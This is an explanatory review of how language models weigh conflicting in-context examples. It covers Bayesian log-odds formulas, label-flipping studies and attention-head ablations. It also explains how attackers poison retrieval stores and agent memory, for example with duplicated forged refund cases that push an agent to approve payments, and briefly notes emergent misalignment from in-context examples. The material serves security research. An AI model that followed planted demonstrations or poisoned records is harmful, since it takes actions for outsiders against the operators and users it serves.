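# Which conflicting in-context demonstrations a model follows, and how attackers exploit it

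## What are conflicting demonstrations?

Conflicting demonstrations are examples in a language model's input that support different answers, or different rules, for the same query. A model can pick up a task from worked examples in its input, and people who supply examples deliberately usually pick ones that agree. But many systems now fill much of the input automatically from document searches, tool results and records of earlier work, often without anyone checking whether the examples are consistent. Which examples the model follows affects the system's reliability, and also its security, because an outsider can sometimes write one of them.

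### What the model reads

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, treats the input as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a browser or a database. The standing instructions at the top, which the operator writes and the user may never see, are commonly called the "system prompt". A message's role does not prove who wrote it, since developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never produced, and a user message may contain a pasted web page that the user has barely read.

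In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of the data side of in-context learning, trace the idea to Brown and colleagues (2020). They write the input as C = {I, S, x_test}, where I is an instruction, S is a set of K pairs, each an input x_i with its answer y_i, and x_test is the new case. Typically, S is a few short sentences, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and x_test is another sentence without a label.

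In that formula, somebody has chosen S. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider view in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, where any earlier text that non-trivially improves a model's later predictions can elicit a kind of in-context learning. Working out what a pronoun refers to would count, and so would following a task description. In this wide sense, a demonstration is an example in the model's input that shows a behaviour or pairs an input with its answer, whether or not anyone meant it to teach.

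### Examples nobody chose

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and adds the results to the model's input before the model answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the standard version. An encoder turns the query and every document into vectors, a similarity function scores each document against the query, and the system passes the k best-scoring documents to the model. The score measures how similar a document is to the query, not whether it is true or agrees with the other documents. If some of the retrieved documents contain solved cases, such as an old forum thread or a resolved ticket, the model receives demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query.

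Agents add more of this material. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools over several steps and reads the results, so any tool that returns past cases also returns examples. Many agents also have a memory, which stores records of past work for use in later tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store each task together with what the agent did, then retrieve the most similar records as demonstrations for the next task. One of their agents, which answers clinicians' questions about health records, retrieves four at a time. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the new output resembled the old output. Some of this resemblance is expected, since similar tasks call for similar answers. But the agents also tended to repeat errors in the retrieved records, and storing everything made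 them perform worse. The health-records agent answered 13% of questions correctly when it saved all its work, 17% with a fixed memory of 100 correct records, and 39% when it saved only work that matched the known answer.

Even a record of real success can mislead an agent. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that agents generally reuse a selected experience without testing whether its assumptions still hold for the current task. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule inferred from experience affects later tasks, from which the agent may then infer another faulty rule.

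An agent can acquire unplanned examples even without a memory store, because its own earlier replies stay in the conversation. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs that agents imitate those replies. Across eight test environments, the small open model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history in view and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. For GPT-4o-mini the gap was 1.4 points. Shortening the history also removes other distracting text, so the scores alone don't establish imitation. The better evidence comes from attention, the mechanism that transformers (the usual architecture of language models) use to carry information from earlier text to later text, through many components called attention heads. As the history grew, attention to the model's own past replies rose while attention to the user's messages stayed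 roughly level.

### Showing, stating and commanding

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. A customer asks for $640 back, and the agent retrieves eight past cases of refund requests above $500. In seven, a clerk sent the request to a manager, and in the other, a clerk approved the refund directly.

Each of these cases is a demonstration. None contains a rule about managers, so the agent has to infer one from what the clerks did. A line in the shop's internal wiki reading "refunds up to $1,000 need no manager" would be a claim, which may be true or false. "Approve this refund now" would be an instruction. A single document could contain all three, and each could push the agent toward paying the $640, but they work differently and call for different defences.

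The difference matters under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default and requires the model to treat any instruction inside them as information. A model that follows this rule won't obey "approve this refund now" when it appears in such text. The rule protects much less against the odd case in the log, because a past case contains no order to refuse and influences the model by being read as information. OpenAI also tells its models not to let such content change how they interpret higher-level principles, but if the developer never wrote down a refund limit, the agent has only the eight cases to guide it.

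Some evidence from inside models supports treating examples and written instructions as separate categories, although Lampinen and colleagues count instructions as another way of eliciting in-context learning. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the internal activity that examples and instructions produce for the same task, and found that the mechanisms overlap only partly. A result about instructions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of examples.

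### Three kinds of conflict

In the refund log, the examples conflict with each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) created a controlled version of this conflict in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. They generate k examples from one rule, r*, then replace the answer at a single position with the output of a different rule, r′. In one task, the rule is a hidden arithmetic operation. In the other, invented words stand for real concepts, so that "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". The models score at chance without examples, so they can't rely on prior knowledge. Correct examples always far outnumber the wrong one, and every example is independent and carries equal evidence. Even so, one wrong example among eight substantially reduced the models' accuracy.

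Examples can also conflict with the model's prior, which is how strongly it favours an answer or rule before it reads the examples. Suppose training has taught a model to firmly expect that large refunds need a second signature, but all eight cases show direct approval. The examples agree with one another, but the model is still less inclined to follow them. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites several studies in which the meanings a model learned in training limited the new mappings it would accept from context. A prior can be a trained habit as well as a belief. Narrow examples of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave broadly, which Afonin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, attribute to a conflict between safety objectives and following the context. Telling models to put safety first reduced the misbehaviour,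 and telling them to put the context first increased it.

In the remaining kind of conflict, the examples contradict an instruction. Here the system prompt requires a manager to approve refunds above $500, but the retrieved cases show clerks approving them themselves. Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested a simplified version in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. They told a model to answer every question in one way, then inserted up to 50 prewritten assistant replies that did something else. When the instruction required a fixed phrase, the 13 models' average rates of following it ranged from 1% to 99%.

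Real inputs mix these conflicts. Camassa and Shiller found that models kept following the instruction longer, on average, when it matched their trained values, so the prior affected the results of an experiment about instructions. Jiao and colleagues' design is valuable because it excludes the prior, but this makes it less realistic, since real case logs are full of records that differ in age, origin and quality.

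### What a careful reader would do

Suppose the system prompt doesn't mention refund limits. A careful clerk with those eight cases and a new request for $640 would send it to a manager, because seven of the cases support doing so and because a needless referral takes only a few minutes, while a wrong approval could lose $640. The clerk would also want to know why the remaining case went differently. If the person who approved it was a manager, all eight cases follow one rule and don't conflict.

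If the odd case is the newest, it is harder to interpret. It could be the first case under a new policy, which would mean the other seven follow an outdated rule, or it could equally be a mistake. The date can't settle this, though a policy notice or a second recent case might. Primacy and recency effects are the extra weight a model gives to what comes first or last in its input, and the last example need not be the newest. Schoch and Ji report that one common practice puts the example most similar to the query at the end, whatever its age.

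Now suppose the log holds five copies of the odd case. They still record one decision, so a careful reader would give them no more weight than a single copy. A statistician might track the evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two rival hypotheses, which is zero when they are equally likely. The total changes with each independent case but not with known duplicates. The repetition effect is the extra weight that a claim or example gains from appearing several times without new evidence.

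Retrieval can amplify the effect of duplicate records. Identical records get identical similarity scores, so if one ranks near the top, the rest rank beside it. With room for only eight cases, five copies of the one approval can displace four of the seven manager cases. That leaves three manager cases and five approvals, so a plain majority vote approves the refund.

If an outsider wrote the odd case, it isn't evidence of how the shop handles refunds, and the clerk would discard it and ask how it got into the log. A forged case can read exactly like a real one, so the clerk needs provenance to tell them apart. Provenance is the record of where content came from and who could have written or altered it.

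*RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should decline to answer from documents they are given, applies a similar standard. The model should answer from an official source when a source of low credibility contradicts it, but decline when, for example, two credible sources give different dates for a treaty. The refund agent can decline by asking the manager.

The treaty dates are claims, however, and much of the evidence on how models handle conflict is also about claims. Jiao and colleagues note that earlier work looked mostly at text classification and question answering, often at conflicts between the input and what the model had already learned. They warn that those findings don't directly apply to inferring a rule. Studies of poisoned document stores also rely on question-answering datasets. There is some reason to expect similar behaviour with demonstrations, because the same network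 processes both as text. But a model can compare a claim about a treaty with what it learned in training, and it has nothing comparable for one shop's refund habits. Applying a result about claims to demonstrations is therefore an inference and should always be labelled as one.

### What an attacker can write

Poisoning means planting content in a document store or memory so that it later steers the model. The planted content may be a false claim or a misleading example. If it is a command, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, meaning an instruction hidden in content the model reads.

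The usual attacker is an outsider who cannot change the model's weights or system prompt. Tran and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker can insert documents into a document store but cannot read or delete the ones already there. The most obvious route is through public web pages, but attackers can also use shared files, support tickets and, if the agent saves them, conversations. The survey describes one attack, MINJA, that adds malicious records to an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. The survey also covers stronger attackers, including some who tamper with training, but they have less need to get the model to follow their examples over conflicting ones.

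When attackers can only add demonstrations, their attacks normally create a conflict with the ones already there. Our refund fraudster can't remove the seven manager cases, so the planted case has to influence the model more than they do or push them out of the input.

Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of targeted queries on which the model gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. If the fraudster targets 100 requests above $500 and the agent approves 30 of them directly, the rate is 30%. Researchers need to compare this with the rate without an attack, because the agent might have wrongly approved five of the 100 anyway. A test that places the poisoned case directly into the input tends to give a higher rate than an attack on the whole system would, because it skips the retrieval step, which might have missed the case.

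## How does a model infer one rule from several examples?

The most developed answer is that a model behaves as if it were weighing rival rules. It starts out favouring some rules over others, each example shifts that preference, and the output follows whichever rule is then most probable. This is Bayesian inference, the standard way to update probabilities with new evidence. Nobody designed language models to do this, so the account has to be judged by how well it predicts their behaviour. Its predictions are good when the examples all agree. It also gives a formula for examples that disagree, but there is much less evidence for that formula.

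### Guessing what kind of text this is

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea that a model infers a rule from examples with the same skill it uses to infer what kind of document it is processing. A biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. The paper calls the hidden property that gives a document this structure its "concept", and training on ordinary text rewards a model for inferring it. If a prompt pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian, then stops after Marie Curie's name, the model can infer the name-to-nationality pattern and continue with "Polish".

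In symbols, the model averages over the concepts it knows:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, and the second factor is each concept's weight given the prompt. A list of examples contains abrupt transitions that a biography would not, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these add noise. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the transitions destroy. The proof uses the ratio of the prompt's probability under each rival concept to its probability under the true one. If the examples are, on average, more probable under the true concept, this ratio shrinks exponentially with their number, and the rival concepts' weights approach zero.

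They also trained small networks on artificial text with this structure. The networks learned from examples in their input, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. The theorem assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, that the model fits that text perfectly, and that every example in the prompt comes from the same concept. The last assumption rules out conflicting examples, so the theorem doesn't cover a refund log with seven referrals and one approval. To analyze that case, we need the arithmetic behind the theorem.

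### From prior to probability

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) expresses the idea as a curve with separate terms for the prior and for how efficiently a model learns from each example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a version simple enough to work out by hand.

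Take two hypotheses: c, the rule that the examples show, and c′, everything else. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the model has read the examples x:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds after reading are the log-odds before reading plus a term for the evidence. The starting value, b, is zero if the model gives the rule even odds, and negative if training has made the rule unlikely.

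The evidence term requires an assumption about how much to penalize a rule for each example it doesn't fit. Bigelow and colleagues take theirs from research on how people learn concepts: a rule loses a fixed amount of log-probability for each such example. If all N examples fit c and none fit c′, then c loses nothing and c′ loses N times that amount, so the evidence for c over c′ grows linearly with N.

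Real models don't learn in a straight line. Earlier measurements had found that a model's error on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α towards a floor, with each further example helping less than the one before. Adding up those errors over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount of N^(−α), which gives:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

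Here γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the rate of diminishing returns. An ideal Bayesian reading independent examples would have α = 0. The discount comes from watching language models, then, and not from Bayes' rule, which makes the formula a hybrid of theory and curve-fitting. (The full version has another term for "steering", which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity.)

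The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts the log-odds to a probability. This form matches the final model, although one equation in the paper inconsistently puts a minus sign in front of the log-odds.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Before any examples, the model follows the rule with a probability of about 0.02. Eight consistent examples raise the log-odds to −4 + √8, or −1.17, and the probability to 0.24. Sixteen raise the log-odds to zero and the probability to 0.50, and thirty-two raise the probability to 0.84. The first example adds 1 to the log-odds, while the sixteenth adds only 0.13.

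The model switches when the two terms cancel, at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a prior twice as strong takes four times as many examples to overcome. At b = −8 the model would need 64 examples to reach even odds, instead of 16.

### Adding counterexamples

When examples disagree, each rule pays for the ones it gets wrong. The evidence is then the difference between the two counts, discounted by the total number of examples N:

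log-odds = b + γ(N_for − N_against)/N^α

Sixteen examples for the rule and four against it give log-odds of −4 + 12/√20, or −1.32, which is a probability of 0.21. The probability was 0.50 without the four counterexamples.

| Examples for the rule | Examples against | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.00 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.17 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
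| 16 | 4 | −1.32 | 0.21 |
| 26 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Getting back to even odds takes about 26 supporting examples, so ten more are needed to make up for four dissenters. Each pair of a supporter and a dissenter adds nothing to the difference but increases the total, which dilutes everything else. Twelve uncontested examples would therefore give 0.37, while sixteen against four give 0.21, even though the difference is the same.

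These figures for mixed prompts illustrate the formula and are not measurements. Every example in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments supported the target behaviour, so they did not fit the formula to mixed prompts. A real model might ignore a single conflicting example, or the example might affect it more than the formula predicts. Jiao and colleagues found that one wrong example among eight substantially reduced accuracy, which suggests that the larger effect is at least possible.

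Still, the formula helps show what an attacker gains. If the refund agent has no prior preference (b = 0), and γ and α are as before, seven referrals and one approval give a 0.89 probability that it sends the new request to a manager. If duplicates of the approval change the count to three referrals and five approvals, the probability falls to 0.33. The formula doesn't account for the five approvals being one decision, or for an outsider having written it. To include that, someone would have to weight each example by its source.

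### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with personality questions, asking the model whether it would make a given statement. The example answers all matched one persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Training gives such answers a low prior probability. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples, drew 100 random sequences for each number of examples, and averaged the results. Across five personas, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's behaviour on held-out data was 0.98. It was about as high for two other models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters.

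They also tried financial news sentences with the sentiment labels swapped. The model needed many more examples here, as expected if the ordinary meanings of words act as a strong prior. The correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.87 on traits the model already favoured.

The 0.98 correlation, however, was measured on held-out steering strengths, not held-out numbers of examples. Every fit had already used results from the whole range of 0 to 128 examples at other steering strengths. The test therefore shows that shifting the prior moves the curve roughly as the formula predicts, but not that someone could use a model's behavior over the first sixteen examples to forecast its behavior after a hundred. Many S-shaped formulas would also correlate highly with curves that climb from near zero to near one.

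The formula also did well on the harder test of predicting the switching point, N*, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 for the three models.

### Can examples change what a label means?

The prior term predicts that if someone labels happy film reviews "negative" and unhappy ones "positive", the examples have to overcome everything the model has learned about those words. Researchers had, in effect, been testing this prediction for years before anyone wrote down the formula. Much of the apparent contradiction between their published results comes from differences in how many examples they used and what they counted as success.

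Min and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), replaced the labels in examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. The result is compatible with a model that uses every label, though some readers took it to mean that models don't learn from the labels at all. Random labels on a task with two possible labels are about half right and half wrong, so in the mixed formula the evidence cancels and the prior determines the answer, which keeps accuracy high if the prior is good.

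Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. Random labels lowered the probability of the right answer on all nine tasks for LLaMa-2-70B, the largest model they tested. Accuracy misses much of this effect because it counts only the top answer, so a rule's probability can rise from 0.02 to 0.24 without changing any output. They also found that examples can teach a new rule. Nearly all the models did better than chance at identifying which of two of the researchers had written a private message, which no model could have known from training.

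Flipping every label is a stronger test than randomising labels, because all the evidence then contradicts the model's prior. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped rule would score near zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing, and the accuracy of many smaller models barely changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior appears with scale.

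Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reported that eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned a rule that flips the labels. Their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero across thousands of predictions. But the measure counts a prediction only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so even a model that had learned the flipped rule perfectly would score zero.

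The paper's film-review results are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 90.4% without examples to 47.4% with eight flipped examples, and it gave the flipped label the other 52.6% of the time. The model seems to have been near its switching point when the experiment ran out of examples, so this is not evidence that it can't abandon the original labels.

In the worked example, the curve rises from a probability of 0.24 after eight examples to 0.84 after thirty-two, so the same model could fail with Krishna Kumar's eight examples and pass with the thirty-two that Wei and colleagues used on two-way tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports that small models, including some with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters, can learn flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. The paper measured improvement as examples accumulated, which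 a model can show long before it mostly follows the flipped rule.

In the formula, scale can affect both terms. A larger model may have a stronger prior and also draw more from each example, and we observe only the combined effect. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B took on a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi et al., 2024) offers a theoretical reason: smaller models concentrate on the most important features of the input, while larger ones cover more features. This makes larger models more responsive to examples and easier to distract with bad ones.

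Wei and colleagues found that versions of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions were better than untuned versions at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at adopting flipped ones. When every label was flipped, the untuned models' accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models' accuracy never fell clearly below chance. In the formula, the training seems to have increased γ and made b more negative, and the change in b had the larger effect on flipped labels.

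Kossen and colleagues gave models as many flipped examples as their input could hold, and the results fit the formula less well. The models learned the flipped rule to better than chance, but they levelled off and stayed less certain than they were with ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues take this as a lasting effect of training that no number of examples can remove. The formula has no ceiling, since γN^(1−α) keeps growing for any α below 1, but the growth can be very slow. With α = 0.9, going from 32 examples to 128 raises the evidence only from 1.41γ to 1.62γ, which would look flat on most graphs. A limited number of examples therefore can't distinguish a true ceiling from very slow growth. Bigelow and colleagues' newer model did attain the flipped behaviour, so at least some of the plateau is probably due to the models of 2023.

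One result also clearly contradicts the two-hypothesis version. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, Krishna Kumar's Llama model scored 40.6% against the true labels without examples and 71.6% with eight examples whose labels were all flipped. The examples must have taught the model something besides the mapping, perhaps what the task was or how to answer it, much as Min and colleagues had suggested.

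### Confidence and plausibility

*ClashEval* (2024) is the closest test of the prior for claims in documents. Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models 1,294 questions, first without help and then with a document whose answer they had sometimes altered. When its own answer had been right, GPT-4o still adopted the document's wrong answer about 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so about 31% of the time. Both models are old now, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

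As a Bayesian would expect, models switched to the document's answer less often when they had put more probability on their own. For each ten-percentage-point rise in that probability, the model preferred the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. The effect is not strong, and a confident model still follows a bad document fairly often.

Plausibility also mattered. In one example, the correct maximum dose of a drug was 30 mg and GPT-4o's unaided answer was 20 mg. The model accepted 45 mg from an altered document but not 300 mg. In the formula, b compares two particular hypotheses, so an implausible rival starts at a larger disadvantage than a plausible one. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed with a small falsehood than a large one.

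These are claims, not demonstrations, so applying the result to demonstrations is an inference. It seems reasonable to expect the effect to have the same direction, but there is no good reason to expect the same slopes. For example, a refund agent trained on ordinary business practice should pick up "clerks may approve $640" more easily than "clerks may approve $640,000".

### When examples teach something else

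The conflicts discussed so far have been between a rule and its opposite. Real examples fit many rules at once, so a model can infer one that nobody intended.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short animal descriptions with labels, then asked them to label a description of a dog. The models had between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters and no instruction training. With balanced labels, Qwen3-8B was right 86% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 42% when seven examples were labelled "cat" and one "dog", and to zero when all eight were labelled "cat".

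Liu presents this as evidence against smooth updating. It does count against the formula above, in which changing the last label adds exactly as much evidence as changing the one before. It counts less against Bayesian inference in general, because a Bayesian might also consider a third hypothesis, "always answer cat". A single "dog" label refutes this rule, but once that label is gone, the rule fits every example. A Bayesian who considered it would therefore also shift abruptly at the eighth example. Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant answer under the Bayesian account.

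Liu's other experiment, which drew its labels from five nonsense words, is harder to explain with the Bayesian theory. The models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative and go back to what the descriptions mean. A defender could reply that the examples still show which answers are allowed. That may be true, but a theory that adds a new hypothesis after every surprising result predicts little. The formula is more credible here than the general theory because an experiment can prove it wrong.

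If the refund agent's search returns eight referrals and no approvals, the agent could infer either "refer large refunds" or "refer everything", because the examples fit both rules. One example of a small refund that a clerk approved would rule out "refer everything".

Even correct and varied examples can mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) negated sentences from film reviews, so that "I can say this film is wonderful" became "I can't say this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative so that it was still correct. They then tested models on ordinary sentences. Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.2% when given 32 ordinary examples and 66.0% when given 32 negated ones.

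Confusion about the task doesn't explain the drop. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the examples' text with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east, accuracy fell only slightly. They give a Bayesian explanation in which the model infers the mapping from text to label, as well as what sort of input to expect and which features matter. A prompt full of negations makes reversing the sentiment look like part of the rule, so the model applies the reversal to sentences that don't call for it.

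The damage was much smaller in larger and newer models. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models were almost unaffected on film reviews, and the strongest recent models stayed within about 2% of their normal accuracy on logic problems. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports from a large set of experiments that accuracy also becomes insensitive to how examples are distributed as their number grows, although prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning remained sensitive. So this is mainly a problem for small models given a modest number of examples, a setup that many cheap retrieval systems use.

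Ordinary retrieval won't catch this problem. The negated sentences were very close to the originals by the usual measures of similarity, and standard keyword searches ranked them in nearly the same places, so a system that picks examples by similarity could easily fetch them. Checking each example for correctness wouldn't help either, because they are all correct.

### Equal evidence, equal weight

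The formula uses only the counts N_for and N_against, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the predicted answer. More generally, if examples are independent and equally informative, any Bayesian learner should give them equal weight regardless of their order.

The order of the examples affects a language model's predictions. Kossen and colleagues showed models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, and the predictions changed when the order did. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) reports that Falck and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with formal statistical tests. Bigelow and colleagues' curves wouldn't show this effect, because averaging over 100 random sequences removes most of the influence of position.

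In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Awada and colleagues (2025) try to defend the Bayesian account on this point. They argue that a model's predictions can be close to Bayesian when averaged over many orderings of the examples, yet lose a measurable amount of accuracy on any particular ordering. They may well be right about the average, but an application sends its examples in only one order, so the answer it gets still depends on that order.

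## What happens inside the model when one example disagrees?

In experiments by Jiao and colleagues, one wrong example among eight lowered accuracy, and most of the errors examined followed that example's rule. The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible and found some candidates, but switching them off helped only modestly.

### One wrong example among eight

In the arithmetic task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. One prompt shows that 8 ? 6 is 14, 3 ? 5 is 8, 7 ? 2 is 5 and 9 ? 4 is 13, then asks for 6 ? 3. Three examples add and one subtracts, so a model that answers 3 instead of 9 has probably followed the subtraction example. In the vocabulary task, "zandolex vundelka" means "purple sheep", several more phrases pair "zandolex" with purple, and one pairs it with blue. The model then has to give the colour in the meaning of a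 new phrase containing "zandolex".

Without examples, the four models got 32–42% of the arithmetic questions right, about what guessing among three operators would give, and 3–8% of the vocabulary questions. With eight correct examples, they scored 75–100% on arithmetic and 84–100% on vocabulary.

Jiao and colleagues corrupted the example at each position in turn. With four examples per prompt, that gave 720 comparisons in the arithmetic task and 1,200 in the vocabulary task. The average loss was 16 percentage points, and the largest was 58, in the arithmetic task. The loss varied with the position of the wrong example.

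When corrupting an example turned a correct arithmetic answer into a wrong one, the new answer matched the planted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. A model that picked a wrong operator at random would match it about half the time. The models made these errors even though they wrote out their reasoning step by step before answering. The errors are more understandable because the prompt asked for "the" operator and never warned that an example might be wrong.

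### Two rules in the middle, one at the end

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers at every position. Jiao and colleagues used two tools to read those numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a layer's activations. Here each probe learned to detect whether a given operator appeared anywhere in the examples. With one corrupted example, the probes detected both the right and the wrong operator, most clearly from the early-to-middle layers onward. This shows that information about both operators is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model was treating the minority operator as a candidate answer, because the probes had been trained to detect an operator even when only one example in four used it.

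The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own last step, which turns the final layer's numbers into word probabilities, to an earlier layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, argue that this is the more meaningful test because it finds information in the form the model later uses. For this test, Jiao and colleagues changed the question so that the model had to name the operator. Neither operator had any appreciable probability until the late layers. In the last layer they show, the right operator had a probability of 0.53 when all four examples agreed. When one of the four was corrupted, the right operator had 0.39 and the wrong one had 0.22, which is more than a third of their combined probability.

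The paper proposes two phases based on these results. In "conflict creation", early and middle layers encode both rules, and in "conflict resolution", late layers choose between them, sometimes badly. This description fits the data, but the timing is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because confidence also appeared only in the late layers when all the examples agreed. These models seem to settle on an answer to this question late whether or not the examples conflict.

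### Finding the heads responsible

The next step was to look for attention heads involved in each phase. For every head and every example, Jiao and colleagues measured A, the average attention the head pays to that example from a position just before the answer. They also measured S, how far the head's output moves when someone corrupts the example:

S = ‖corrupted output − clean output‖ / ‖clean output‖

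Vulnerability heads are those with a high product A × S. Both factors have to be large, so a head doesn't qualify if it attends heavily to the third example but produces nearly the same output when that example is wrong. Vulnerability heads cluster in the early and middle layers.

Each head's output raises or lowers the scores of possible next words, so one can calculate how much more it raises the score of the right rule's answer than that of the wrong rule's. Susceptible heads are those for which this difference drops most when one example changes. They cluster in the late layers.

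Neither score proves that a head causes errors. To test that, the researchers ablated (switched off) the heads and reran the arithmetic task with one example still corrupted. The table gives the relative change in accuracy across runs with five, eight and ten heads off.

| Model | Vulnerability heads off | Susceptible heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.58% to +8.49% | +8.21% to +10.33% | −4.67% to −0.85% |
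| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.03% to +11.12% | +0.93% to +4.34% | −4.38% to −0.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.88% to +1.94% | +1.58% to +1.94% | −4.24% to −0.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.97% to +4.63% | +1.30% to +2.00% | −4.92% to −0.93% |

The random heads are a good control. Switching off parts of a network usually lowers its accuracy, so even a small gain suggests that the chosen heads were doing harm. But only two settings, one for each type of head, reached the improvement of "over 10%" reported in the paper's summary. The gains are also relative, so a 10% gain on 60% accuracy is six points. For Llama-3.2-3B, switching off five vulnerability heads had no effect, eight gave the 11.12% gain and ten gave 8.21%, which is not the pattern one would expect if the heads were cleanly ranked by how much harm they do.

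Qwen3-4B adopted the planted operator in 81% of its new errors, yet no ablation improved it by even 2%. Either the scores missed the heads that matter in this model, or the effect is spread over far more than ten heads. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the same heads, or any small set of heads, may not matter in a much larger one.

Some evidence suggests that the late-layer weakness is general. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Ablating susceptible heads picked using the vocabulary task raised accuracy under corruption in the arithmetic task by 3.80% on average. The two types of head also seem connected, since ablating vulnerability heads made the leading susceptible heads less responsive to the wrong example. It also reduced the variance in damage across positions by 12–23%.

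A wrong example also makes the model less certain on average. In Qwen3-4B, average uncertainty about the next word, measured as entropy, rose from 0.095 to 0.116 when one example was wrong. The standard deviation was about 0.02 in both conditions, so the entropy values overlap too much to flag a single bad prompt. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that seven models show "latent awareness" of contradictory evidence but resolve it poorly. The evidence in that study consists of claims rather than demonstrations, so it is only a parallel.

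### An earlier search, with every label wrong

Halawi and colleagues had looked for harmful heads three years earlier, starting from a known mechanism called the induction head. Suppose a text runs A B C A B. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, an induction head attends to that position and makes C more likely to come next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, explains that these two heads are enough to continue a repeated sequence in a two-layer model, while larger models do it in more complicated ways. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning.

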